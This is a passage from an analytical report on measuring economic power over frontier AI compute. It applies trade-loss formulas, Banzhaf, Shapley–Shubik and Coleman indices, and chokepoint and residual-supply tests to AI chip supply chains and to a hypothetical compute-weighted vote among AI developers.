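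The trade data behind Clayton and colleagues' values of σ are also not direct evidence about AI chips. The choice of σ matters a lot for Anthropic, which relied on Trainium2 for about half of its capacity. If Trainium2 also made up 52 percent of its spending on compute, losing those chips would reduce Anthropic's effective compute by 14 percent with σ at 6, 31 percent with σ at 3, and 77 percent with σ at 1.5. The lowest value might suit the first weeks, when Anthropic would have to move its software and find other data centres, and the highest might suit a period of several years. Clayton and colleagues' estimates are for the medium run, when buyers have had time to rethink all of their purchases.

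Analysts also need to translate a percentage loss into an outcome that someone can check. A developer that loses 29 percent of its compute could finish the same training run in 41 percent more time if its remaining chips can handle a run of that size. Otherwise, it can't complete the run at all.

Governments and companies also differ in how much they can take away. A government can often get other suppliers to join in, as when the United States presses SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to take part in financial sanctions. Ω then covers everything the group supplies. A company can usually withhold only its own products, and even those may reach the buyer through others, as Western goods have continued to reach Russia through Turkey and Central Asia. Clayton and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the loss by the probability that the cutoff works, so a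 supplier whose embargo has an even chance of failing has half the power it would have if the embargo were certain to work.

The target of a threat also matters. A government deciding whether to give in has to consider the effect on its whole economy, while a single firm considers only its own losses. A supplier that wants something from an industry may therefore find it easier to pressure the firms one by one.

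An actor can also withdraw as a customer. The damage then depends on how far the seller has to cut its price to find another buyer. Clayton and colleagues show that a fall in the price of a country's exports hurts it in the same way as a rise in the price of its imports. With σ at 3, β at 1 and imports making up 90 percent of spending, a 20 percent fall in the export price costs about 18 percent of output. If the price doesn't fall, the country loses nothing. While AI chips are scarce, a supplier that loses one customer can probably sell to the next in the queue at the same price, so most customers have little power of this kind.

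### Cutting world trade one pair at a time

In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) ran removal tests on world trade, using a table of what 50 industries in each of 80 economies bought from one another in 2022. For each of the 3,160 possible pairs of economies, they simulated cutting trade in both directions, let buyers and sellers everywhere look for new partners, and calculated how much economic activity each side lost.

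Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume that a tenth of the banned trade continues despite the ban, and that 30 percent of the rest finds no new partner. A buyer therefore loses 27 percent (0.9 × 0.3) of what it used to get from the other country. A firm that loses a supplier looks for the same input among its other suppliers, in proportion to what it already buys from each. A firm that loses a customer looks for buyers among its other customers in the same way.

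Bhattathiripad and Veetil set σ between different inputs at one half, so a shortage of one input does more harm than its share of costs would suggest. Suppose a factory buys all of its coal from the other country, and coal makes up a tenth of its inputs. If it loses 27 percent of its coal, the productive value of all its inputs combined falls by about 3.6 percent, compared with 2.7 percent under a simple average. The factory then delivers less to its customers, who produce less in turn. Bhattathiripad and Veetil repeat the calculation until these knock-on effects settle down. Although σ is below 1, production doesn't stop altogether, because no buyer loses all of any input.

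They define power as the asymmetry between the two sides' losses. If a and b are the losses of the two countries, each as a percentage of its own economic activity, the asymmetry is

(a − b) / (a + b)

The asymmetry between two countries is zero when both would lose the same percentage of their activity if they stopped trading, and close to 1 when nearly all the proportional damage would fall on the first country. If Canada and the United States stopped trading, Canada would lose 9.3 percent and the United States 1.0 percent, an asymmetry of 0.80 in favour of the United States. In a break between China and the United States, China would lose 1.4 percent and the United States 0.6 percent.

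In the median pair, one side loses 4.4 times as much as the other. Only about one pair in seven is close to balanced, with the larger loss at most 1.5 times the smaller. The United States loses less than the other economy in all 79 of its pairs, and China does in all of its pairs except the one with the United States.

Much of this comes from differences in economic size. In the median pair, one economy is about five times as large as the other, but their dollar losses differ only by a factor of about 1.3. A similar dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy, so the larger economy is the stronger side in 94 percent of pairs.

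When one economy is no more than twice the size of another, the smaller one has the upper hand in 23 percent of pairs. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, for example, but Australia has the upper hand because it sells Korea fuel and ores that Korean factories cannot easily replace. Korea loses about $4.60 of economic activity for each dollar of these purchases it can no longer make, while Australia loses about $1.70 for each dollar of lost sales.

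Asymmetry can give the wrong answer about who is pivotal. A small company that makes only one part might stop selling it, losing all of its own business and cutting its customers' output by 30 percent. The asymmetry is 0.54 against the small company, which makes it the weaker side. But if its customers' output is the outcome in question, the company is clearly pivotal. Asymmetry is more useful for judging whether an actor would carry out a threat, since an actor that would suffer more than its target has good reason not to.

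### The record of past sanctions

Bhattathiripad and Veetil also checked their measure against 45 decisions to restrict trade in goods, made between 1998 and 2022, by running the model on the trade table for the date of each decision. They reasoned that a government has little reason to start a contest it expects to lose, so the side that starts one should usually be the stronger. The side that moved first was the stronger in 32 of 36 cases. The other nine decisions were retaliations, and the stronger side made only three of them.

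They found the same pattern in the Global Sanctions Data Base, a larger collection compiled by other researchers. The country or group imposing sanctions was the stronger side in 170 of 185 episodes. Among the 109 episodes in which neither the United States nor China imposed sanctions, it was the stronger side in 94.

These results only modestly support the model. The United States and China account for 17 of the 36 first moves, and both are stronger than almost everyone in the model, so those cases had little chance of contradicting it. Always picking the larger economy would presumably have worked about as well, since the larger economy is nearly always the stronger one. The comparison also tests only who starts sanctions, not whether the targets lost as much as the model predicts, and a removal test depends on getting those losses right.

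### What fixed prices leave out

In their main calculations, Bhattathiripad and Veetil hold prices fixed to find out what a country would lose if a relationship broke off today. Over a longer period, prices would rise for whatever had become scarce. Buyers who could manage with less would cut back, leaving more for those who could not, and suppliers would pay for overtime and build new plants. None of this happens in the model. No industry produces more than it did before the break, workers stay in their industries, and no firm buys from a supplier it has never used.

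Bhattathiripad and Veetil tried a version with flexible prices and found that the ranking of countries changed little. Price changes helped the stronger side more than the weaker one, so the gap widened more often than it narrowed. The ranking was also stable when they varied their other assumptions, with at least 99 percent of pairs keeping the same stronger side across 13 combinations.

The size of the losses is much less certain. It rises almost in proportion to the share of displaced trade that finds no new partner, so a share of 60 percent would give losses nearly twice as large as a share of 30 percent. An error in this share affects both sides of a pair, so it mostly cancels out of the ratio between them. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's ratios are therefore their most reliable results, but they help least with a removal test for frontier AI, which has to estimate the size of the loss itself,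 such as whether a training run would slip by a month or by a year.

In Clayton and colleagues' formula, the remaining suppliers can provide any quantity at the old price, while in Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model they can never exceed their old output. For AI chips, the cap on output is probably closer to the truth in the first few months after a supplier withdraws, when factories are already full. Unlimited supply at the old price becomes more plausible over several years. An analyst could use the two assumptions to set rough limits on the loss, then narrow the range with data on each supplier's capacity.

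### Adjustment before a cutoff

Buyers often start adjusting before a supplier withdraws. In Clayton and colleagues' model of trade, a country that expects no disruption specialises in what it makes best and buys everything else. If it expects a ban on certain imports, it makes those products itself and keeps buying the rest. Making them itself costs more, so it also uses less of them. Companies do something similar with "China+1", the practice of having at least one supplier that doesn't depend on China.

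A little diversification helps most when dependence is nearly total. With σ at 3 and β at 1, a buyer that spends 99 percent of its budget with one supplier would suffer a 90 percent loss if cut off. Moving 9 percent of its budget elsewhere would reduce that loss to 68 percent. For a buyer that starts at 50 percent, the same shift reduces the loss only from 29 to 23 percent. For this reason, Clayton and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that countries could gain a lot of security by finding second sources for a few critical inputs, without giving up much trade.

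A good second source can be hard to find when a product improves as more people use it. Clayton and colleagues' main example is an international payment system. People want to use the system that everyone else uses, so the alternatives stay small and work poorly, and whoever controls the main system gains power over its users. The software that developers use to program AI chips plausibly works similarly. If so, σ would be low when a dominant chip supplier withdrew, but should rise as developers moved to the alternatives and improved them.

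A dominant supplier can also discourage its customers from looking elsewhere by keeping prices low, which makes an alternative harder to justify, or by committing not to exploit its position. Clayton and colleagues find that a powerful country can gain power by accepting limits on its demands, because other countries then have less reason to protect themselves. Rewards are also less likely than threats to push customers toward alternatives, because a buyer that turns down a reward is no worse off than before and has no loss to prepare for.

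A removal test should therefore state how much warning buyers get. With a year's notice, a developer can stockpile chips, sign contracts with other cloud companies and adapt its software. Its current spending may not show how well prepared it is. For example, a developer might give a second supplier just 5 percent of its orders, mainly to keep that supplier ready to expand. With σ at 3, the formula would give a loss of 78 percent if the main supplier cut the developer off, which could be far too high.

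Diversification also protects a buyer only if its suppliers don't withdraw together. Suppose a buyer gives two suppliers 45 percent of its spending each and a third 10 percent. With σ at 3 and β at 1, losing either large supplier cuts output by 26 percent, but losing both cuts it by 68 percent, well above the 52 percent sum of the two separate losses. Clayton and colleagues see the same effect in finance, where the American coalition already controls most of what many countries buy. They estimate that the coalition would gain considerably more power if Singapore joined.

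## Testing coalitions: the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

A test that removes one actor at a time can miss power that several actors hold together. Suppose a supply chain consists of one foundry, two chip designers and three developers, and a training run needs only the foundry, at least one designer and at least one developer. If a single designer or developer withdraws, another can take its place, so the test gives every designer and developer a score of zero. Only the foundry gets a positive score, even though the run could not go ahead if all three developers withdrew.

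An analyst could test groups as well as single firms. Six firms can form 64 groups, counting the empty one, but the 64 results are hard to turn into a score for each firm. Researchers who study voting have the same problem, because one voter in a large assembly can rarely change a result alone. Their best-known solutions are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index.

### Winning coalitions and swings

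Both indices start from a simple game: a set of actors and a rule that says whether each possible coalition wins or loses. A coalition wins if its members can together bring about the stated outcome. They need not have agreed on anything. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) stress this point in *A Priori Voting Power* when they complain about the word "coalition". The rule must meet three conditions: the coalition of all actors wins, the coalition with no actors loses, and a winning coalition still wins if another actor joins it.

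The last condition holds in most votes but can fail in an industry short of chips. An extra developer might bid for the same chips and leave nobody with enough for the run. The analyst can avoid this problem by defining "taking part" as being willing to help with this particular run, since one more willing firm can't prevent the run.

In the six-firm example, the foundry is a veto player, meaning that it belongs to every winning coalition. A winning coalition must also include at least one of the two designers, which gives three possibilities, and at least one of the three developers, which gives seven. Therefore, 1 × 3 × 7 = 21 of the 64 possible coalitions win, and the other 43 lose.

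A member has a swing in each winning coalition that would stop winning if that member left. The foundry has a swing in all 21 winning coalitions, because no coalition can win without it. Each designer has 7 swings, in the winning coalitions that include it but not the other designer. Each developer has 3, in the winning coalitions that include it but neither of the other developers.

The Banzhaf index divides an actor's swings by the number of coalitions that contain it. With n actors, that number is 2ⁿ⁻¹, so

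Bᵢ = (swings of i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

For six firms the divisor is 32, and the foundry scores 21/32, or 0.66. This is the probability that the foundry's choice determines whether the run happens if each of the other five firms decides whether to join by tossing a coin. L. S. Penrose worked out the measure in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf independently reinvented it in 1965. Banzhaf cared only about voters' relative power, so many people divide each score by the total to get shares that add up to 1.

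Felsenthal and Machover express the index in money. Someone who will gain £1 million if a vote passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and who knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters, should pay up to £1 million times Bᵢ for control of voter i's vote. With the same stakes on the training run in the six-firm example, control of the foundry's decision would be worth about £656,000 and control of a developer's about £94,000.

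The Shapley–Shubik index imagines instead that the actors join one after another. In each order of joining, exactly one actor turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The index is the share of all orders in which actor i does this:

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every losing coalition that would win if i joined, and s is the number of actors in that coalition. The factorials count the orders in which those s actors come first, then i, then everyone else.

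The foundry completes a winning coalition unless it joins before both designers or before all three developers. It joins before both designers in 1/3 of the orders, before all three developers in 1/4, and before all five firms in 1/6. The last group is counted in both of the others, so it is added back once, and the foundry's index is 1 − 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/6 = 7/12. Of the 720 possible orders, the foundry completes the coalition in 420, each designer in 96 and each developer in 36.

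| | Foundry | Each designer | Each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if this firm alone withdraws | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swings | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Banzhaf index, as a share of the total | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 7/12 (0.58) | 2/15 (0.13) | 1/20 (0.05) |

Both indices rank the firms in the same order and give the developers some power. The foundry has 7 times a developer's power by the Banzhaf index and nearly 12 times by the Shapley–Shubik index.

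These scores depend as much on the rule for which coalitions win as on the firms. If the run were so large that it needed chips from both designers, only 7 coalitions would win. The foundry and both designers would have 7 swings each, and each developer would have 1. This rule may be more realistic for the largest runs, since either designer alone might not be able to supply enough chips.

### How the removal test fits in

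*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of measures called semivalues, which includes both indices. Each semivalue averages the difference an actor makes to coalitions of the others, and semivalues differ only in how much weight they give to coalitions of each size. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same total weight to every size, from no other firms up to all five. The Banzhaf index gives the same weight to every coalition, so middle sizes count for more because there are more coalitions of those sizes. Putting all the weight on the coalition of all the other firms gives the removal test.

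Reliability engineers reached nearly the same mathematics by a different route. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) matches the components of a machine to actors, and sets of components that keep the machine running to winning coalitions. But engineers usually have some idea of how reliable each component is, so they have no reason to assume that it is as likely to work as to fail.

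Suppose each firm in the six-firm example takes part with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The foundry's participation determines whether the run happens if at least one designer and at least one developer take part, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. A designer's participation is decisive if the foundry takes part, the other designer doesn't, and at least one developer does, which has a probability of about 0.090. For a developer, the probability of being decisive is about 0.009. As each firm's probability of taking part approaches 1, these three scores approach 1, 0 and 0, which are the results of the removal test.

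Chip suppliers deliver nearly all the time, so a coin toss is a poor forecast of what they will do next month. The engineers' version is probably better for accidents at single firms, but it is reliable only if firms drop out independently. An export ban could stop both designers from selling on the same day, and multiplying two small probabilities would then badly understate the danger. With the coin toss, the analyst at least has to consider what happens when several firms are missing.

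### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things, although textbooks often present them as rival measures of the same thing. The Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from bargaining theory and estimates how much each actor can expect to get of a fixed prize that the members of a winning coalition share. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the bargaining idea is fully coherent, and they reject the popular view that the index depends on voters really queuing up in random order.

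Frontier AI raises both questions. The Banzhaf index is better suited to whether a training run takes place, because that is a question about influence. How the foundry, designers and developers will split the income from the run is a question about a prize, for which the Shapley–Shubik index may give a rough first guess, though actual prices depend on contracts and on who is able to wait.

Shares can also hide differences in influence. Three voters with one vote each have a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 whether they decide by majority or by unanimity. The Banzhaf index, before conversion to shares, is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, so each voter is twice as likely to settle the outcome under majority rule.

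Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by the economist Dennis Leech of corporations with a few very large shareholders and a great many small ones. Experts' judgements of the large shareholders' real power agreed much better with the Banzhaf index than with the Shapley–Shubik index. This only weakly supports using the Banzhaf index on a supply chain, because shareholders vote under written rules and suppliers don't.

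### Power to prevent and power to initiate

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action. The power to prevent is the member's number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, and the power to initiate is the same number divided by the number of losing coalitions. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech 2002) uses these measures to compare voting rules for the International Monetary Fund and the EU's Council of Ministers.

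| | Foundry | Each designer | Each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent the run | 1 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| Power to initiate the run | 21/43 | 7/43 | 3/43 |

The foundry can always stop the run, but its agreement would start the run in only 21 of the 43 cases where it is not going ahead. The other 22 cases lack a willing designer, a willing developer, or both. The Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the two Coleman measures, so the foundry's score of 0.66 doesn't show that it is far better at blocking a run than at starting one.

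The same figures apply to stopping the run. A coalition can stop it if the remaining firms can't carry it out on their own. There are 43 such coalitions, and the minimal ones are the foundry alone, the two designers together and the three developers together. Every firm has as many swings as before, but its two Coleman measures swap values. The foundry's power to initiate a stop is 1, and its power to prevent one is 21/43. A government that wants to stop training would therefore look first for a firm with a high power to prevent the run, while a government that wants to build a national AI project would also need to know who else has to join.

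### A vote weighted by compute

A second game shows what the indices reveal beyond each company's share of the compute in use. Suppose the five largest US developers agreed that a joint safety standard would bind them all once developers with more than half of their combined compute accepted it. Nobody has adopted such a rule. If each developer's weight is Epoch AI's median estimate of its compute for December 2025, the five have about 6.13 million H100-equivalents in total, and a winning coalition needs more than 3.06 million.

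OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reach that total together. If only one of them accepts, it needs any two of Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI. If neither accepts, the other three can't reach it. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore have 8 swings each, and the other three have 4 each. SpaceXAI has as much power as Anthropic, even though Anthropic uses nearly twice as much compute. The Shapley–Shubik index gives similar results, with 0.30 for each of the top two and 0.13 for each of the others.

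Felsenthal and Machover give an odder example from an actual voting body, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, where Luxembourg had one vote from 1958 to 1972. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, and every other member had either 4 votes or 2. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made the difference. Luxembourg therefore had no power under that rule, despite having nearly 6 percent of the votes.

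The table shows how the swings change with different estimates or a different rule. The final column uses the medians again but requires more than two-thirds of the compute.

| Developer | Medians | OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of their intervals | DeepMind at the bottom of its interval | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
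| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of their intervals, OpenAI can win with either Anthropic or DeepMind, and SpaceXAI has half as many swings. With DeepMind at the bottom of its interval, DeepMind and Anthropic trade places. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the same at that estimate as at the median, so the coalition indices reflect a change that the concentration index does not. However, the coalition indices also jump at thresholds that the data are too rough to locate.

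The choice of which computers to count as a company's is enough to cross one of these thresholds. Epoch AI counts the computers on which cloud companies serve Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. It tries to leave out the computers on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, which could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding 15 percent to OpenAI's median would let it form a winning coalition with Anthropic alone, and the swings would become 10, 6, 6, 2 and 2. The ranking of Anthropic and SpaceXAI therefore depends partly on whether Microsoft's computers serving OpenAI's models are counted as OpenAI's.

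The results also depend on which developers are counted as voters. The five don't include the leading Chinese labs, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also treats as frontier developers. If a sixth developer with more than about 525,000 H100-equivalents joined the agreement, OpenAI and DeepMind could no longer win as a pair.

Raising the quota shifts power from passing a standard to blocking it. Under the majority rule, 16 of the 32 possible coalitions win, and OpenAI's power to prevent and power to initiate are both 1/2. Under the two-thirds rule, only 8 win, so its power to prevent rises to 3/4 and its power to initiate falls to 1/4. If the standard needed unanimous consent, every developer would have a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/31. SpaceXAI, which uses only about a third as much compute as OpenAI, would then have the same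 power.

### Who counts as one actor

The six-firm example treats the foundry as a single actor. Suppose the foundry buys all of its lithography machines from one company, and an analyst lists that company separately. A run now needs the machine supplier, the foundry, a designer and a developer. Nothing about the industry has changed, but the Shapley–Shubik index now gives the foundry and the machine supplier 0.39 each. Their combined score is 0.78, up from 0.58 when they were counted as one actor. Each developer's score falls from 0.05 to 0.024.

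An analyst could keep adding suppliers, since the foundry also needs chemicals and the packaging plant needs glass cloth. If each of these inputs had only one supplier, every addition would raise the veto players' combined share and shrink everyone else's. A ranking by Shapley–Shubik index could then mostly reflect how finely the analyst had divided each part of the chain.

Coleman's power to prevent is more stable when the machine supplier is added. There are still 21 winning coalitions, and the firms' swings are still 21, 7 and 3, so the power to prevent stays at 1 for the foundry, 1/3 for each designer and 1/7 for each developer. The machine supplier also scores 1. This makes power to prevent the safest of these measures for a supply chain with many sole suppliers, but it still depends on how the analyst counts substitutes. If one of the three developers split into two, each able to do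 the run, every developer's power to prevent would fall from 1/7 to 1/15.

Which actors belong on the list depends partly on the period, because a training run on chips that already exist doesn't need the machine supplier. The analyst therefore has to draw up a separate list for each period, which means the firms' scores are not strictly comparable across periods. Felsenthal and Machover warn against that comparison with an example from the Council of Ministers. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's chance of settling a vote fell, but its share of the total Banzhaf power rose, only because most other members lost more.

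Separate companies can also act as one. If the three developers in the six-firm example agree to take part only together, their bloc becomes a veto player. The foundry and the developers' bloc then each have a Shapley–Shubik index of 5/12, and each designer has 1/12. The Owen value is calculated by first giving each bloc a share, then dividing that share among its members, taking account of what each could contribute to the other blocs. The three developers are interchangeable, so each gets 5/36, or about 0.14, compared with 0.05 when they acted separately.

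The gain comes from the agreement, since no developer has bought a chip or hired anyone. It depends on all three developers keeping to the agreement. If one leaves and is willing to do the run, the foundry and a designer no longer need the other two.

Actors don't always gain power by voting as a bloc. In the 1958 Council, France and Germany each had a Banzhaf index of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three would have scored only 0.75 as a bloc. The index is the probability that a member's vote is decisive, and France and Germany can both be decisive in the same vote, so adding their scores counts some votes twice.

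### When firms can't all deal with each other

The game so far assumes that any designer can supply any developer. In practice, a developer may have no contract with a supplier, or its software may not run on that supplier's chips. The Myerson value, introduced by Roger Myerson in 1977, accounts for these limits by adding a network to the game. Members of a coalition can work together only if a chain of links within the coalition connects them. The Shapley formula is then applied to what the connected members can achieve.

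Suppose the foundry deals with both designers, but the first designer sells to all three developers and the second to only one. A coalition of only the foundry, the second designer and developers it doesn't sell to now loses, so the number of winning coalitions falls from 21 to 18.

| Firm | Any designer can supply any developer | Second designer supplies one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 0.58 | 0.53 |
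| First designer | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Second designer | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Developer that can use both designers' chips | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Each of the other developers | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The developer with two sources now has three and a half times as much power as each of the others, although all three could do the same run. Its position seems close to that of a developer that has paid to adapt its software to more than one kind of chip. A removal test would not show this difference, because the run still goes ahead if any one designer or developer withdraws.

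### The argument over preferences

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), political scientists who study the European Union, sharply criticized these indices in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* They argued that the indices either leave out members' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also objected that no index captures the strategic effects of legislative procedure, such as who gets to make the first proposal. They wanted researchers to model each actor's choices directly.

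The vote weighted by compute shows how much preferences can matter. Based on the voting rule alone, Anthropic ranks equal third in power, with 4 swings at the median estimates. Meta and SpaceXAI are on opposite sides in all 4. If those two companies always voted the same way, Anthropic's vote would never change the result. OpenAI, DeepMind and the Meta–SpaceXAI pair would then have equal power, because any two of them could win.

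Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices measure the part of a member's power that comes from the voting rule alone, before anybody knows the issue or the members' opinions of it. They are not meant to predict who will get their way. Germany's influence in the Council also depended on its diplomats, its money and how much it cared about the issue. But the people who write a voting rule have to decide how many votes to give Germany without knowing these things for every future decision. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't guarantee that everyone will do equally well.

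*More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999) criticizes the way the indices treat ignorance. An index that gives every possible state of the world the same probability depends on how the analyst divides up those states. The six-firm example has this problem, because two descriptions of the same industry give the foundry different scores. If the analyst lists the firms separately, the foundry's Shapley–Shubik index is 7/12. If the analyst asks only whether the foundry, some designer and some developer are taking part, there are three necessary requirements, and the foundry's index is 1/3.

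The reply works well for people drafting an agreement. A future pause on training might last through changes of management and several generations of models, so its drafters would have good reason to assess the rule apart from today's preferences. The reply works less well for a supply chain, where no constitution gives a foundry its position and the analyst usually knows a good deal about what the firms want. A foundry that depends on chip orders for most of its income is unlikely to decide at random. For supply chains, it seems best to use the list of winning coalitions to identify who could stop a training run, and then to assess separately who would be willing to.

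Procedure also matters there. Orders reach the foundry through the designer, so a designer can turn down a customer before the foundry has anything to decide. Neither index accounts for who moves first, though an analyst could include the order of moves in a model of bargaining between particular firms.

### Applications

No published study seems to apply the Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index to frontier AI or the AI chip supply chain, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest work is on other kinds of network. Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein (2014), in *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games*, study computer networks in which different owners control the servers. A coalition wins if its servers, together with some that never fail, connect every pair of servers that the network's operator considers essential. Owners with high scores control likely points of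 failure, so the operator could spend more on maintaining their servers.

The method could be applied to AI chips by treating each firm as a server and each contract as a cable. But any working server can pass on a message, whereas making a chip also requires specific inputs in the right order. A firm that makes memory can't replace one that makes processors, however well connected it is. The rule for which coalitions win would therefore have to list what each step needs, as the six-firm example does.

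Bozzo, Franceschet and Rinaldi (2018), in *Vulnerability and power on networks*, use the Shapley value to find actors on whom many others depend. They call a group vulnerable if it has more members than neighbours. Six people who are connected only to one central person have a vulnerability of 6 − 1 = 5. If the six had six neighbours between them, their vulnerability would be zero. Developers that all rent from one cloud company would be vulnerable. However, the measure counts connections and not the capacity each one provides, so a second supplier with a few chips would lower the score as much as one with a million.

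Calculating the indices gets harder as the list of actors grows, because each extra actor doubles the number of coalitions. Six firms have 64 coalitions, which a person can check by hand, and thirty have about a billion, which a computer can still manage. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the calculation for general networks belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast method. They give a fast method for tree networks, where only one path connects any two points. The AI supply chain isn't a tree, because several designers share a foundry and several developers share a designer.

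For most questions about frontier AI, finding out how well firms can replace one another is probably harder than computing the indices. A simple game records only whether each coalition wins or loses, but the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas also work if each coalition is assigned a number, such as the chips it could deliver in a year. A supplier whose withdrawal would delay a run by six months would then score higher than one whose withdrawal would delay it by a week. Estimating these numbers requires a removal test for every coalition, and there is often little evidence even for a single firm.

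## Chokepoints in chip production

Nobody has enough data to run a removal test on most of the firms that help make AI chips. People who study trade and sanctions often ask a simpler question, which is whether a firm or country controls a chokepoint. A supplier can use a chokepoint against a particular buyer only if supply is concentrated, substitutes are not available in time, and the supplier can refuse that buyer while serving others.

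### Published criteria

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three conditions for a chokepoint between countries. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. The controlling side must be able to hurt its target badly while suffering little harm itself. Fishman thinks the market share usually has to be close to 90 percent, roughly China's share of rare-earth refining.

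A high share of supply doesn't create a chokepoint if new suppliers can start quickly. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American shops ran out when China kept its masks at home. But within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to start producing. China also risks little by withholding rare earths. It earned about $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting them and magnets made from them, but Fishman cites an estimate that it would cost the United States more than $600 billion to lose 30 percent of its supply of just one rare earth, neodymium.

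Käseberg, who writes about European policy, gives a similar list and adds the risk that the controlling country will use its position. Both lists mix what an actor could do with what it would be willing to do, but a supplier is still pivotal even if halting supply would ruin it.

The kind of power a supplier has depends heavily on whether it can refuse particular buyers. Nvidia knows who its customers are, so it could refuse one of them. Nittobo sells glass cloth to laminate makers, so it would struggle to cut off one AI developer without cutting off everyone.

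Trade data alone can suggest many possible chokepoints. According to Ulgen's *Geopolitics of EU Economic Security*, the European Commission identified 137 products in 2021 for which the EU depends heavily on imports from outside the bloc. *Identifying European trade dependencies* (Mejean and Rousseaux, 2025) argues that a full assessment must also consider the substitutes that buyers could find at home and abroad.

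Even a small alternative supplier can greatly reduce a dominant supplier's power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a country with 95 percent of a market has far more power than one with 85 percent, as their loss formula implies. But an alternative supplier helps only if it has enough to sell. Suppose a firm makes 90 of the 100 units of a component sold each month and refuses to serve a buyer that needs 5. Its rivals make the other 10, so the buyer can get its 5 by outbidding their usual customers, who then turn to the large firm. A buyer that needs 30 can get at most 10 this way. If the large firm stops selling to everyone, 90 units are missing no matter who outbids whom.

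The political scientist Claas Mertens looks for chokepoints among individual products, because customers may be able to replace one of a firm's products easily but not another. His *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* identified four sources of chokepoints: international network effects, technological advantages, localised raw materials and monopsonies (markets with one dominant buyer). In a book he is still writing, Mertens (2026) now lists platform, know-how, fixed-capital and market-access chokepoints.

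These types of chokepoint probably differ in how long they take to replace. An EUV machine looks like a know-how chokepoint, since a rival would need years of experience to build one, however much it spent. A memory factory is closer to fixed capital, which a rival can duplicate with enough money and time. Nvidia's chips and the software written for them resemble a platform, which becomes easier for each user to leave as others leave.

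### The pivotal supplier test

None of these criteria takes account of how much buyers need at a given moment. Electricity regulators can't ignore this, because power is hard to store and demand changes by the hour. They call a supplier pivotal if all the others together can't meet demand. The residual supply index, which Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, presented for California's grid operator, adds how close the others come:

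RSI = (total capacity − one supplier's capacity) / demand

A supplier is pivotal if its index, the supply available without it divided by demand, is below 1. In California's peak hour of 2001, total supply was 47,155 megawatts and demand was 45,197. The largest supplier had 3,683 megawatts, so its index was 0.96. It had less than 8 percent of total supply, but it could have caused a shortage by withholding its power. A common screen at the time flagged only suppliers with more than 20 percent.

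The index works the same way for an invented memory market in which three suppliers can make 55, 25 and 20 units a month.

| Supplier's capacity | Index when demand is 95 | Index when demand is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1.14 |

When demand is 95, the industry has only 5 units of spare capacity, so even the smallest supplier is pivotal. When demand is 70, it has 30 units to spare, and only the largest supplier is pivotal. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated from capacity, is 4,050 in both cases.

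Suppliers can also be pivotal together. When demand is 70, the two smaller firms could cause a shortage if both stopped producing, because the largest can make only 55. *Pivotal Oligopoly in Electricity Markets* (Perkehodstev, Lave and Blumsack, 2002) finds that prices may rise well above cost when two to four firms are pivotal as a group, even if none is large enough to fail a regulator's test alone. Sheffrin suggested requiring an index above 1.10 in 95 percent of hours, partly to allow for collusion. The middle firm's index of 1.07 would be too low.

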